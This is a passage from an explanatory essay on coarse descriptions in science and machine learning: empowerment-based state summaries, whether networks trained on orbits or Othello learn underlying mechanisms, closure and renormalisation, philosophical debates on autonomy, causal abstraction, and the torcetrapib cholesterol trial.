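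A state can need one summary as a starting point and a different one as an outcome. Suppose an agent walks up to a door that is locked half the time. The agent reaches the locked door and the open door in the same way, so they have the same summary as outcomes, but they need different summaries as starting states because only the open door lets the agent go further. In a small example, forcing both kinds of summary to merge the same states cut the agent's empowerment from one bit to zero.

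Even together, the two summaries can miss a feature that matters for control. Bastankhah and colleagues guarantee that the summaries capture every relevant feature only if those features change without randomness and any two outcomes can be reached from some common starting point in a fixed number of steps. The agent then has a different skill for each outcome, so the network must distinguish the outcomes to identify the skill.

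The researchers also added random noise to the observations in a simulated maze, a four-legged robot and a kitchen. The learned summaries were roughly a thousand times more sensitive to the real features than to the noise. In all three environments, agents that learned tasks from these summaries earned more reward than agents that learned from the noisy observations.

The noise in these experiments was irrelevant to the reward, which is the case the theory covers. Bastankhah and colleagues define "control-relevant" without mentioning goals, so the term covers only what the agent can change and what affects those changes. A red light at an empty junction doesn't physically stop a car, so it counts as irrelevant unless the state includes the fine. An agent with these summaries could therefore be able to drive anywhere but lack the information to tell when it was allowed to go.

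Empowerment is supposed to select which details a model keeps, but it also depends on those details. A forager that can't tell full bushes from stripped ones can't count stripping a bush as an effect of its actions. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) reports that empowerment is sensitive to how the agent represents the world, and leaves open how the two are related. The method in *INFOrmation Prioritization through EmPOWERment in Visual Model-Based RL* (2022) keeps as much information as possible about the image but gives priority to whatever the agent's last action influenced.

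### Predicting orbits without learning the forces

A network can achieve a low loss without representing the mechanism behind its observations. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of the planets by assuming that they moved in ellipses, but he couldn't explain why they did. Isaac Newton's law of gravity explained why, and also applied to things other than planets. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits also learns Newton's law.

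A *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models, with 109 million parameters learned to predict each planet's next position after training on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

The researchers then *fine-tuned* the network, which means training it further on a new task. The task was to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which according to Newton is

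F = G · m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. After fine-tuning on 1% of the positions in our solar system, the network still predicted the forces badly. The researchers also fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems, and used a program to search for formulas that matched its predictions. Five samples of systems gave five different formulas, all of them wrong. Three of the five didn't include distance at all, such as F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). A simple method that used the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

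The search program will produce some formula even for nearly random predictions, so the results show that the network predicted forces badly, but not that it contained five separate laws. The force also can't be calculated from a planet's path alone, because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit. A heavy planet and a light one can follow the same path under very different forces. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two correct forces from each test system in the training data, which left only the effect of distance to work out. They also tried pairs of bodies with more similar masses, and the network again failed to recover Newton's law.

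### Grouping positions by their legal moves

Vafa and colleagues also developed a more general test of how a network generalises from a few examples. One setting is a line with five positions. A walker starts at position 1 and can step left, step right or stay put, but can't step off the line. The moves "right, right, left" end in the same place as the single move "right". A network that has learned to predict legal moves might track the walker's position or rely on some other pattern.

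To find out, the researchers chose 100 sequences of moves and gave each a label of 0 or 1. The labels were random, except that sequences ending in the same position always got the same label. They fine-tuned the network on these examples and recorded the labels it gave to new sequences. They repeated this with 100 sets of examples and calculated two scores:

- *Respecting state*: how consistently the network gives the same label to two sequences that end in the same state.
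- *Distinguishing state*: how well the network avoids treating sequences alike when they end in different states.

On both scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both scores are needed because a network that gave every input the label 0 would respect state perfectly without distinguishing anything.

The researchers applied the same test to the board game Othello, where the state is the arrangement of pieces. These are some of the scores:

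| Network | Line: respects | Line: distinguishes | Othello: respects | Othello: distinguishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Transformer without earlier training on moves | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

Every network trained on moves had a top prediction that was always legal on the line and legal at least 99% of the time in Othello. Yet in Othello, the trained transformer was no better than an untrained one at treating games alike when they had reached the same board, and it was worse at telling different boards apart.

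This is partly because the networks tended to group states by which moves were legal next. On the line, positions 2, 3 and 4 allow the same three moves. In Othello, many different boards share the same legal moves. The transformer's score for distinguishing boards was 0.46 when they had the same legal moves and 0.63 when they didn't, and the other networks followed the same pattern. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often got the pieces wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged.

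This grouping is enough to name a legal next move, but not to keep naming legal moves after that. Two steps left in a row are legal from position 3 but not from position 2, and a network that stored only the group couldn't distinguish these cases. A transformer doesn't have to store the position, because it can process the whole list of moves each time. LSTM and Mamba-2 instead update a running summary after every move, which may be why they did better on the line, though Vafa and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

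The networks had learned something about the board despite their low scores. Training on moves raised the transformer's accuracy on a new task, judging which colour had more pieces, from 75% to 96%. The scores also depend on the number of examples. With 500 examples instead of 100, the transformer became better at distinguishing boards (0.85) but worse at respecting them (0.58). The test therefore measures what a network does by default with few examples, rather than what information it contains.

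These results are compatible with Richens and colleagues' theorem that sufficiently general agents must learn how their actions change the world, because the theorem concerns agents that achieve goals, whereas these networks only predict sequences.

### Ellipses or forces

The network may have failed to learn Newton's law because of how Vafa and colleagues set up the task. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network treated each bin as a separate word. At the start of training, it had no information about which bins were close together. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found that the trained network had only partly learned this. In its internal representation, a circular orbit became four fuzzy clouds. Such a poor representation of distance would make it hard for the network to learn how gravity depends on distance.

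More data would help, but finer bins need more of it. In a simpler experiment with waves, Liu and colleagues fitted a formula implying that doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

Another solution is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found it worked less well than bins. Liu and colleagues suggest this was because the network uses each prediction as the input for the next, so small errors build up until the planet crashes into the sun or flies away. They fixed this by adding random noise to the positions during training, which taught the network to cope with slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than bins.

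Even then, the network didn't necessarily represent forces. What it represented depended on how many past positions it could use. Liu and colleagues checked this with *linear probes*, which are simple formulas that try to read a quantity from the network's internal numbers. This table gives the R² of the probes:

| Past positions available | Shape of the ellipse | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
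| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

With 100 positions, the network can work out the ellipse and continue it, as Kepler did. With only two, it needs something closer to Newton's approach. Two positions show how far the planet moved in the last step, and without gravity it would move the same distance again in the same direction. For short steps, this gives

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (length of step)².

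The only difficult part is the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass, so a network that predicts well from two positions has to compute something very close to the force.

The network with 100 positions made more accurate long-range predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Someone choosing between the two networks by accuracy would therefore pick the one that represents forces less well.

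Liu and colleagues' result is also narrower than a discovery of Newton's law. They chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's law has this form. All their orbits were around a sun of the same mass, so two positions were enough to determine the next. In Vafa and colleagues' simulations, the sun's mass varied, so a network would need more than two. A probe also shows only that a network contains some information, but not that the network would use it in a new task, which is what Vafa and colleagues tested.

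The difference between the two networks should matter most when something interferes with an orbit. Suppose an asteroid knocks a planet onto a new path. After two observations, the network that uses two positions would have only points from the new path, while the network that uses 100 would still be fitting one ellipse to points from two orbits. But if the sun lost half its mass, both networks would probably be wrong, because neither was trained on orbits around a lighter sun. Liu and colleagues expect networks that represent mechanisms to do better in unfamiliar situations, but present this as speculation.

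All these networks are small and learned from one kind of data, so the results don't apply directly to large language models, which have also read about physics. Vafa and colleagues tested three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They gave each model a planet's path and the size of the force at ten points, without saying that these numbers were forces, and asked it to fill in the rest. Most of the answers were poor. The models' training text covered Newton's law, so they may have failed to recognise that it applied to a list of unlabelled numbers. The test used only five solar systems and one way of asking, so it can't settle whether larger models represent the mechanism.

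## Why coarse descriptions work in science

Newton could calculate the planets' orbits without knowing about their rocks and weather. Most sciences leave out far more. An economist can forecast the price of wheat without knowing what is happening in any farmer's brain, even though the price depends on farmers' decisions. The economist uses *coarse variables*, which summarise many finer ones, just as temperature summarises the motion of many molecules. A coarse description has *closure* if its current values predict its future values as well as the finer details would.

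A chain with three states illustrates closure. Suppose a photocopier is on its first day after a repair (a), on a later working day (b) or broken (c). State c always leads to a. From either a or b, the chain goes to c with a probability of 0.3 and otherwise to b. Merging a and b into one state, "working", doesn't make forecasts of breakdowns any worse, because the risk is 0.3 in both.

Now suppose a copier that survives its first day becomes more reliable, so that the chance of going from b to c is only 0.1. The risk of a breakdown is then 0.3 on the first working day and 0.1 on every later one. The copier works for eight days between breakdowns on average, and one of those is a first day, so someone who knows only that it is working today would put the risk at 0.125. That figure is too low on the first day and too high on every later one. A logbook showing whether the copier was broken yesterday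 would correct the forecast. The merged process now has a memory, since its past helps to predict its future even when its present state is known.

Kemeny and Snell call a chain *lumpable* if all the detailed states in a group have the same chance of moving to any given group. This is the bisimulation test without actions or rewards. Only the first of the two copiers passes it.

### Interchangeable parts

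Few groupings of states pass this test, yet science has found many useful ones. One reason is that many systems have interchangeable parts. In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) give the example of the Ehrenfest model, a simple picture of a gas in two connected chambers. Each step selects one molecule at random and moves it to the other chamber with a fixed probability, q. With 40 molecules, there are over a trillion possible arrangements, but the number in the left chamber can take only 41 values. If that number is 30, the chance that the next step reduces it is q × 30/40, whichever 30 molecules they are. The current number in the left chamber is therefore enough to predict the probabilities of later numbers.

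If one molecule moved half as often as the others, the forecast would also depend on where that molecule was, so closure would fail.

The same reasoning can reduce the computation a simulation needs. In some models of refugee movements, the number of people in each camp has closure, so a researcher who wants only those numbers doesn't need to simulate each person.

Interchangeability is a strong assumption. Rosas and colleagues also claim closure for the energy of the *Ising model*, which represents a magnet as many tiny magnets, called spins, that each point up or down. They assume in their proof that swapping any two spins leaves the energy unchanged, but this isn't true in the standard Ising model, where each spin interacts only with its neighbours. Suppose the spins form a large ring and the energy depends only on the number of boundaries between up and down. A single down spin among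 up spins has two boundaries, and so does a run of three down spins, so the two arrangements have the same energy. Flipping the single spin removes both boundaries, but no single flip can do that to the run of three. The current energy alone is therefore not enough to predict the next energy.

### Fast parts and slow wholes

A second reason is that many systems consist of groups whose members affect each other strongly and other groups only weakly. In 1961, the economists Herbert Simon and Albert Ando analysed such systems, which Simon later called *nearly decomposable*. Over a short time, each group behaves almost as if the others didn't exist. Over a longer time, the members of each group settle into a stable relation to each other, and one variable per group is enough to describe what happens next.

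Suppose an office building has thick walls between rooms and thin partitions between the desks in each room. The temperature difference between two desks in the same room shrinks by 20% a minute, while the difference between two rooms shrinks by 1% a minute. If the desks start 8 degrees apart and the rooms 10 degrees apart, then after half an hour the desks differ by a hundredth of a degree and the rooms still differ by 7.4 degrees. One temperature per room is now enough to forecast the rest of the day, unless somebody turns on a heater under one desk, which would keep recreating the difference between desks that the forecast leaves out.

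Separated timescales make closure approximate, while interchangeable parts can make it exact. A system can have both. Rosas and colleagues describe a walker who moves at random around a network of tightly linked communities and only occasionally crosses from one to another. The walker's current community has exact closure because all links between communities are equally strong, as are all links within them. It would have closure even if the links between communities were as strong as those within them.

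### Averaging again and again

Physicists have a more general way to find out which details fade at larger scales, called the *renormalisation group*. It tracks how the parameters of a model change as the description gets coarser:

1. Group neighbouring parts into blocks and replace each block with a summary, such as its average.
2. Rescale the units so that the blocks can play the role of the original parts.
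3. Find the parameters that a model of the original kind would need to produce the behaviour of the blocks.
4. Repeat with the blocks as the new parts.

A parameter is *irrelevant* if it shrinks towards zero over these rounds, *relevant* if it grows, and *marginal* if it stays the same.

A simple case is a particle that hops at random along a line, with each hop independent of the others. We can add the hops in pairs and divide each sum by √2, which keeps the typical spread the same. After ten rounds of this, each combined hop contains 1,024 of the original hops.

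| Property of the hops | After one round | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average hop (drift) | × 1.41 | × 32 |
| Variance (spread) | × 1 | × 1 |
| Skewness (lopsidedness) | × 0.71 | × 0.03 |
| Excess kurtosis (weight of extreme hops) | × 0.5 | × 0.001 |

The drift is relevant, the variance is marginal and the rest is irrelevant. Two particles that move by very different rules can therefore look the same after many steps. Suppose one particle always hops one place left or right, with equal probability. Another stays put three-quarters of the time and otherwise hops two places left or right, again with equal probability. Their hops have the same average and the same variance. The particles are easy to tell apart after one step, but after 100 steps each has about a 3.5% chance of being more than 20 places from where it started.

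This works only if huge hops are rare enough for the variance to be finite. If they aren't, a few of them can dominate the total no matter how many hops we combine.

Physicists call large-scale behaviour *universal* when many different detailed models lead to it. The Ising model, for example, describes both magnets near the temperature at which they lose their magnetism and fluids near the point where liquid and gas become indistinguishable.

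### Measuring which parameters still matter

Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013), in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, measured how parameters lose their influence as observations get coarser. They used the *Fisher information matrix*,

g_μν = −Σ P(x) · ∂² log P(x) / ∂θ_μ ∂θ_ν,

where P(x) is the probability of an observation x, the θs are the parameters and the sum runs over all possible observations. The matrix measures how much the observations change in response to small changes in the parameters. Its eigenvectors are combinations of parameters, and each eigenvalue measures the influence of one combination. If one eigenvalue is a hundred times smaller than another, it takes a hundred times as much data to measure that combination equally well.

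Their first model was a particle on a line with seven parameters, one for the chance of staying put and one for each of the six nearest places it could hop to. These numbers didn't have to add up to 1, so particles could multiply or disappear. After one step, the particles' positions gave equally good information about all seven parameters. After several steps, the combination of parameters that set the growth in the number of particles had the most influence, followed by those that set the drift and then the rate of spreading. Combinations that affected only the finer shape of the distribution became harder and harder to measure. Even the rate of spreading became harder to measure, but more slowly.

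The second model was an Ising model on a 64-by-64 grid at its critical temperature, where it is on the verge of becoming magnetic. It had 13 parameters, one for an outside magnetic field and 12 for the interactions between nearby spins. At each stage of coarsening, the researchers kept half of the remaining spins, in a checkerboard pattern, and ignored the others. Two combinations of parameters kept almost all their influence, one that set how far the temperature was from the critical point and one that was the outside field. The influence of the other combinations shrank at every stage.

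Physicists already knew from the renormalisation group which parameters mattered in these two models, so the results mainly confirm that Fisher information identifies the same ones. Machta and colleagues also found a similarly wide range of eigenvalues in models from other fields, including one of signalling inside cells, where no systematic method of coarsening was available. This wide range helps explain how a biologist can make good predictions with badly measured parameters, but it doesn't give the biologist a coarse theory. It also depends on what the biologist observes, and wouldn't appear in experiments designed to measure one parameter at a time.

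*Numerical parameter space compression and its application to microtubule dynamic instability* (2018) used the same approach on microtubules, the tiny tubes in cells that alternate between growing and shrinking. According to the paper, the effective parameters are usually combinations of the original ones, so a modeller can't always simplify a model by removing individual parameters.

A model can be simplified by merging states or by reducing the number of parameters. *Invariance before structure* (2026) calls these state-space and parameter-space compression. Counting the molecules in a chamber merges states, which simplifies the description of what the gas is doing now. Replacing seven hopping probabilities with a drift and a rate of spreading reduces the number of parameters, which simplifies the rules for how the system changes.

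### Parameters that fade but still matter

It is tempting to conclude that a modeller can set any irrelevant parameter to zero. Physicists call a parameter *dangerously irrelevant* if it shrinks under repeated averaging but still changes the large-scale behaviour. A standard example is a simple formula for the energy of a magnet,

energy = r·m² + u·m⁴,

where m is the strength of the magnetism. In a theoretical magnet with more than four dimensions of space, u is irrelevant at the critical point. Below the critical temperature, r is negative, and the magnet settles where the energy is lowest, at m² = −r/(2u). If r is −1 and u is 0.01, m is about 7. If u is 0.0001, m is about 71. Setting u to zero would make the magnetism infinite, because nothing would be left in the formula to stop it growing.

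For a three-dimensional example, suppose the spins in a magnet can point anywhere around a circle but slightly prefer six directions. This preference fades under averaging at the critical temperature, but at lower temperatures it determines which directions the whole magnet can settle in.

Fisher information doesn't rule out this mistake, because it measures the effect of small changes around one setting of the parameters. It doesn't measure what happens if the modeller removes a parameter or moves to a temperature where the system behaves differently.

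### Does the coarse level do any work of its own?

Philosophers disagree about what the success of coarse descriptions implies. Jerry Fodor argued in his 1974 paper "Special Sciences" that sciences such as economics and psychology are autonomous, meaning they have their own laws, which don't reduce to physics. One of his examples was Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. Money can be coins, paper or shells, so a physical description of everything that counts as money would be a long list of things with nothing physical in common.

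*Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn't physics matter more?* (Robertson, 2021) reviews Barry Loewer's objection that Fodor's claim has two readings and neither gives him what he wants. It could mean that economists don't need to study physics, which is true, but perhaps only because the physics of an economy is too hard to calculate. Or it could mean that the economic facts could have differed even if every physical fact had been the same. Fodor couldn't accept this, since he believed the physical facts fix all the others.

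Daniel Dennett's "Real Patterns" (1991) takes a middle position between treating coarse things as extra ingredients of the world and treating them as useful fictions. For Dennett, a pattern is real if it allows a more efficient description of the data than listing every detail. His example was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. A *glider* is a group of five cells that recreates its shape one square further along a diagonal every four steps. Someone who knows this can predict that after 400 steps it will be 100 squares away, without calculating the state of any cell. The prediction fails if the glider hits something. Dennett thought a simpler description was worth such errors, and that two observers could reasonably choose different patterns because they tolerate different errors.

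A compact description could still describe something that has no effects of its own. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim raised this worry about the mind. Suppose thirst makes somebody reach for a glass. If every physical event with a cause has a sufficient physical cause, then activity in the person's neurons is already enough to move the arm. Unless the movement has two separate sufficient causes, thirst either is that neural activity or does nothing. Kim concluded that anyone who wants thirst to have effects should reduce it to something physical. He still thought large objects could have causal powers. A ten-kilogram table can do things that none of its parts can, and its weight is a physical property.

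Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, asks which changes would make a difference to an effect. Suppose an experimenter has trained a pigeon to peck at red targets. Changing the target from scarlet to blue would stop the pecking, so the shade matters. But changing it from scarlet to maroon makes no difference, because the target is still red. Woodward calls this *conditional irrelevance*, meaning that once the coarse variable (here, whether the target is red) is fixed, changing the details doesn't alter the effect.

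Conditional irrelevance requires every physical form of a coarse thing to have the same effect. This is a stronger requirement than Fodor's point that one coarse thing can take many physical forms. The second photocopier, for example, can be "working" in two ways, but one is more likely to lead to a breakdown than the other.

For Woodward, red and scarlet can both be causes of the pigeon's pecking, because setting the target to either one can change what the pigeon does. He avoids Kim's competition between levels by treating causes as things that make a difference. Someone who thinks a cause must physically produce its effect can reply that Woodward has changed the subject. Robertson points out that the competition can also return within Woodward's kind of causal model. If the model must include the exact shade whenever it includes redness, the shade accounts for all the pecking and redness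 seems to do nothing. One proposed solution is to include a detail only if it makes a difference beyond that made by the coarse variable.

Franklin-Hall (2016) argued in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem* that Woodward's approach can't justify stopping at the coarse level. If a better explanation answers more questions about what would happen if things were different, then a complete physical explanation should always be better than a coarse one. Woodward replies that he compares only explanations that somebody can actually produce, and nobody can derive the stock market from particle physics. Richard Feynman, who helped create the quantum theory of electrons and light, said in the 1950s that he didn't understand superconductivity, even though he knew the underlying physics.

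Woodward's first reply depends on human limits, but his second doesn't. If the details are conditionally irrelevant to an effect, a coarse explanation that omits them is as good as the detailed one for that effect, though not better. Franklin-Hall wanted a reason to think the coarse one was better, and Woodward doubts there is one.

Franklin-Hall also objected that the approach could recommend variables that are too coarse. If the pigeon also pecks when someone tickles it, "red target or tickling" covers more cases than "red target" alone. Woodward replied that the target and the tickling should be separate variables because an experimenter can change one without the other. A blindfold would stop the pigeon responding to the target but not to the tickling, and the merged variable would hide this difference.

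Details are seldom completely irrelevant. Nearly every arrangement of molecules in an evenly spread gas will stay evenly spread, but a few would send all the molecules into one corner. Robertson therefore requires only that

P(A | B and b) ≈ P(A | B),

where A is the effect, B is the coarse fact and b is the detail. This makes autonomy a matter of degree, and it can hold for one fact in a science and fail for another. Evolutionary biology can explain why robins migrate without mentioning quantum mechanics, but Robertson argues that explaining how they navigate requires it. Woodward similarly expects that facts about the brain will improve many psychological explanations.

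### When a coarse process runs like software

Rosas and colleagues turn autonomy into mathematical tests for processes that change over time. They start from the way a computer can add two numbers without the result depending on the exact state of its electrons, and ask when natural systems have coarse levels that behave like software. They define three kinds of closure:

- *Information closure*: the coarse process's own past predicts its future as well as the full detailed past does.
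- *Causal closure*: sorting detailed histories by what they imply for the coarse future gives the same categories as sorting coarse histories that way.
- *Computational closure*: the simplest machine that could generate the coarse process is a merged version of the simplest machine that could generate the detailed one.

They prove that the first two are equivalent. For coarse variables that depend only on the present detailed state, both also guarantee the third, but the third doesn't guarantee either of them. For example, suppose the photocopier has a 0.3 risk of breaking down on humid days and a 0.1 risk on dry ones, and each day is equally likely to be humid or dry, regardless of the day before. Someone who sees only whether it is working would put the risk at 0.2 every day, and a logbook of past breakdowns wouldn't improve that estimate, but checking the weather would.

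| Photocopier | Does a logbook help? | Do details help someone who has the logbook? | Information and causal closure | Computational closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same risk every day | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Higher risk on the first day | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Higher risk on humid days | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The machines help separate interesting cases of closure from trivial ones. A series of fair coin tosses has information closure because no information about the past, however detailed, helps to predict the next toss. But the simplest machine that generates the series has only one state, so Rosas and colleagues classify it as computationally trivial. A more interesting case is a *Hopfield network*, a simple model of memory in which artificial neurons settle into stored patterns. The network's current similarity to each pattern is enough to predict how those similarities will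 change, without knowing which neurons are active.

Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that their method is hard to apply to data from large systems, because the machines can be too big to estimate. Their causal closure also needs careful interpretation. The copier with a higher risk on its first day satisfies it despite not being lumpable, because its working state can be read from the logbook. But if a technician replaces a broken copier with one that has already survived its first day, the forecast from the logbook is still a risk of 0.3, while the true risk is 0.1. Rosas and colleagues therefore guarantee predictions about interventions only when the detailed description is complete and its probabilities still hold after the intervention. With the first copier, the technician can install either kind and the forecast remains correct.

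## When a coarse variable stands for a cause

A coarse variable can predict well and still mislead someone who tries to change it. For example, the photocopier's logbook predicts breakdowns well until a technician swaps the machine. To treat a coarse variable as a cause, an agent needs to know that setting it to a given value has the same result however the agent sets it. *Causal abstraction* is the theory of when this holds.

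### Two routes to one answer

In this theory, a causal model is a list of variables, each with an equation that determines its value from the variables that directly affect it and from outside influences. An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. In a model of a room with two bulbs and a window, removing a bulb replaces its equation with "off", but daylight still comes through the window.

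Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, asked when two models with different amounts of detail can both be right about the effects of interventions on one system. The comparison needs four things:

1. A fine model, with a list of the interventions allowed on it.
2. A coarse model, with its own list of interventions.
3. A map τ that turns each fine state into a coarse state.
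4. A map ω that turns each fine intervention into a coarse intervention.

The coarse model is sound if intervening and then summarising gives the same result as summarising and then intervening. For every allowed fine intervention i,

τ(result of i in the fine model) = result of ω(i) in the coarse model.

If chance affects the outcome, the "result" is a probability distribution. Rubenstein and colleagues call a coarse model that passes this test an *exact transformation* of the fine one.

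Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, give the example of an election with 99 voters in three groups of 33. A campaign can run either, both or neither of two advertisements. The fine model has a variable for each vote, while the coarse model has only the number of votes from each group and the winner. If everyone in a group has the same chance of being persuaded by the advertisements, a strategist can work with the group totals and get the right odds for every choice of advertisements. But if somebody could bribe voter 3, no intervention in the coarse model would clearly correspond to the bribe.

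Averages can work the same way. Suppose several radiators heat several rooms, and a unit of heat from any radiator raises the rooms' temperatures by the same total amount, though different radiators warm different rooms. The average output of the radiators then determines the average temperature, regardless of which radiators are on. Rubenstein and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear models. If one radiator is next to an open window, the average output is no longer enough to determine the average temperature, because less of that radiator's heat stays in the rooms.

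They also put conditions on ω. Every coarse intervention must correspond to at least one fine intervention, so that somebody could carry it out. If one fine intervention adds to another, as removing both bulbs adds to removing one, their coarse versions must not conflict. Without the second condition, leaving the real system alone could count as an intervention in the coarse model.

Beckers and Halpern objected that these conditions still leave too much freedom in matching interventions. Suppose two models describe the same pair of dials, but the first dial controls the second in one model and the dials are independent in the other. If the only intervention allowed in the first model is to set the first dial, and the only one allowed in the second is to set both dials to the same value, then ω can match these interventions so that both models always give the same dial settings. Each model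 is then an exact transformation of the other, even though the first dial controls the second in only one of them.

Beckers and Halpern solve this by letting τ determine ω. A fine intervention corresponds to a coarse one only if τ maps the fine states it leaves possible onto exactly the coarse states that the coarse intervention leaves possible. The two dial models have the same states and τ leaves each state unchanged, so setting a dial in one model can correspond only to setting the same dial in the other. They expect the most useful case to be *constructive abstraction*, in which each coarse variable summarises a separate set of fine variables, as each group's total summarises its members' votes.

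### Two ways to raise cholesterol

In a 2004 paper, Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines used total cholesterol to show how a coarse variable can fail as a cause. Most of the cholesterol in the blood travels in two kinds of particle, low-density lipoprotein (LDL) and high-density lipoprotein (HDL). Doctors once thought that total cholesterol determined the risk of heart disease, and researchers tested this by assigning people to diets that changed the total. According to Rubenstein and colleagues, some experiments found that a higher total increased heart disease, while others found the opposite. The usual explanation is that LDL is harmful and HDL is protective, and that different diets raised different kinds.

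Some invented numbers show the problem. Suppose a risk score rises by 2 for each unit of LDL and falls by 1 for each unit of HDL. All these changes raise the total by 10:

| Change in LDL | Change in HDL | Change in risk score |
|---|---|---|
| +10 | 0 | +20 |
| 0 | +10 | −10 |
| +5 | +5 | +5 |
| +20 | −10 | +50 |

Raising total cholesterol by 10 has no single effect, because the result depends on the split between LDL and HDL. Spirtes and Scheines call an instruction like this an *ambiguous manipulation*. In Woodward's terms, the split is not conditionally irrelevant, because it still matters once the total is fixed.

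Randomized trials of two diets can find opposite effects and both be correct, because each measures the effect of its own diet. The results conflict only if the researchers describe both as the effect of total cholesterol, and larger trials wouldn't resolve that conflict.

Total cholesterol may still be useful for prediction. Suppose that in some town, people whose total is 10 units higher have on average 9 more units of LDL and 1 more of HDL, so their average risk score is 17 higher. An insurer could use that figure, but a doctor couldn't use it to predict the effect of a diet unless the diet also raised LDL and HDL in a nine-to-one ratio. If every available diet did so, total cholesterol would be a sound coarse cause for that set of diets, until someone invented a diet that raised only HDL.

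### How wrong a coarse cause can be

Few summaries in science pass an exact test. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, therefore measure how far apart the two routes can get:

error = the largest distance, over all allowed interventions and outside conditions, between τ(fine result) and the coarse result.

A coarse model is an approximate abstraction to within α if this error is at most α. The researcher chooses the measure of distance, and that measure can ignore outcomes that don't matter for the purpose. In the cholesterol example, suppose the only interventions are a diet that adds 10 units of LDL and one that adds 10 units of HDL. The best single prediction for "raise the total by 10" is +5, which is off by 15 for either diet.

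Beckers and colleagues take their main example from the climate. Chalupka and colleagues had grouped detailed maps of wind speeds over the equatorial Pacific into a few coarse states, and done the same for sea surface temperatures. One of the temperature states corresponded to El Niño, the periodic warming of that part of the ocean. The coarse model's predictions were informative but not exact, which Beckers and colleagues think is normal for high-level models in science.

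The largest error can come from an intervention that nobody would perform. Roasting one corner of a room and freezing the rest could bring it to an average of 70°F, but a heater with a fan doesn't do this. Beckers and colleagues therefore offer a second measure, which weights each fine intervention by how likely it is to be used to carry out the coarse one. If 90% of the diets that raise total cholesterol do it through LDL and 10% through HDL, a prediction of +20 has an average error of 3, though it is wrong by 30 for the HDL diets. The average is reasonable for someone who can't find out how a change will come about, but a doctor choosing between the diets can find out and should look at LDL and HDL separately.

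### The torcetrapib trial

Replacing total cholesterol with LDL and HDL solves the problem in the invented example because the risk score depends on nothing else. Real patients' risk depends on more than these two numbers, as Pfizer found with its drug torcetrapib. The drug blocks CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL particles and into LDL and similar particles. Blocking it raises HDL and lowers LDL, so patients should have benefited from both changes.

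Philip Barter and colleagues reported the main trial, ILLUMINATE, in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2007. It included 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease. All took atorvastatin, a standard drug that lowers LDL, and a randomly chosen half also took torcetrapib. After a year, HDL in the torcetrapib group had risen by 72% and LDL had fallen by 25%. But the trial stopped early, in December 2006, because more people were dying in that group than in the group taking atorvastatin alone.

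| Outcome | With torcetrapib | Without torcetrapib |
|---|---|---|
| Major cardiovascular events | 464 | 373 |
| Deaths from any cause | 93 | 59 |

Torcetrapib raised the rate of cardiovascular events by about 25% and the death rate by about 58%. Because few patients died, the true increase in the death rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 14% to 119%.

One explanation is that the drug did something besides block CETP. Systolic blood pressure rose an average of 5.4 mmHg. Potassium in the blood fell, while sodium and aldosterone, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain salt, rose. Within the torcetrapib group, deaths were more common among people whose potassium had fallen the most. This link is weak evidence because potassium loss wasn't randomly assigned, and those people may have been sicker to begin with.

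Another explanation is that blocking CETP is itself harmful, perhaps because the extra HDL particles don't work properly. Barter and colleagues couldn't rule this out, but later trials of similar drugs make it less likely. Dalcetrapib raised HDL by about a third and made no difference to cardiovascular events. Anacetrapib doubled HDL and reduced major coronary events by 9%, roughly what one would expect from its effect on LDL and similar particles. Neither drug raised blood pressure much.

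The torcetrapib trial can't prove that HDL doesn't protect the heart, though it is sometimes cited as proof. The drug changed HDL, LDL, blood pressure and hormones at once, and any benefit from HDL could have been smaller than the harm from the other changes. The trial did establish that torcetrapib was harmful, and that a treatment can improve the markers and still make patients worse. From a starting LDL of 80 and HDL of 50, the invented risk score would have fallen by 76. The score has no variable for blood pressure, so it couldn't represent all of the drug's effects.

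The case against HDL rests more on other evidence, including the later trials. In 2012, Benjamin Voight and colleagues also found that people with a gene variant that raises HDL, but has little effect on other risk factors, had no fewer heart attacks. So the protective effect in the textbook version of the cholesterol example is doubtful. HDL levels may be more a sign of good health than a cause of it. Or perhaps only some kinds of HDL particle help, in which case HDL is ambiguous in the same way as total cholesterol.

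Markers can also be causes. The European Atherosclerosis Society concluded in 2017 that LDL causes heart disease, partly because many inherited gene variants and several drugs that work in different ways all reduce the risk roughly in line with how much they lower LDL. If a variable has about the same effect however people change it, they have much less reason to worry that it leaves out an important distinction.

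### When the summary has already lost the distinction

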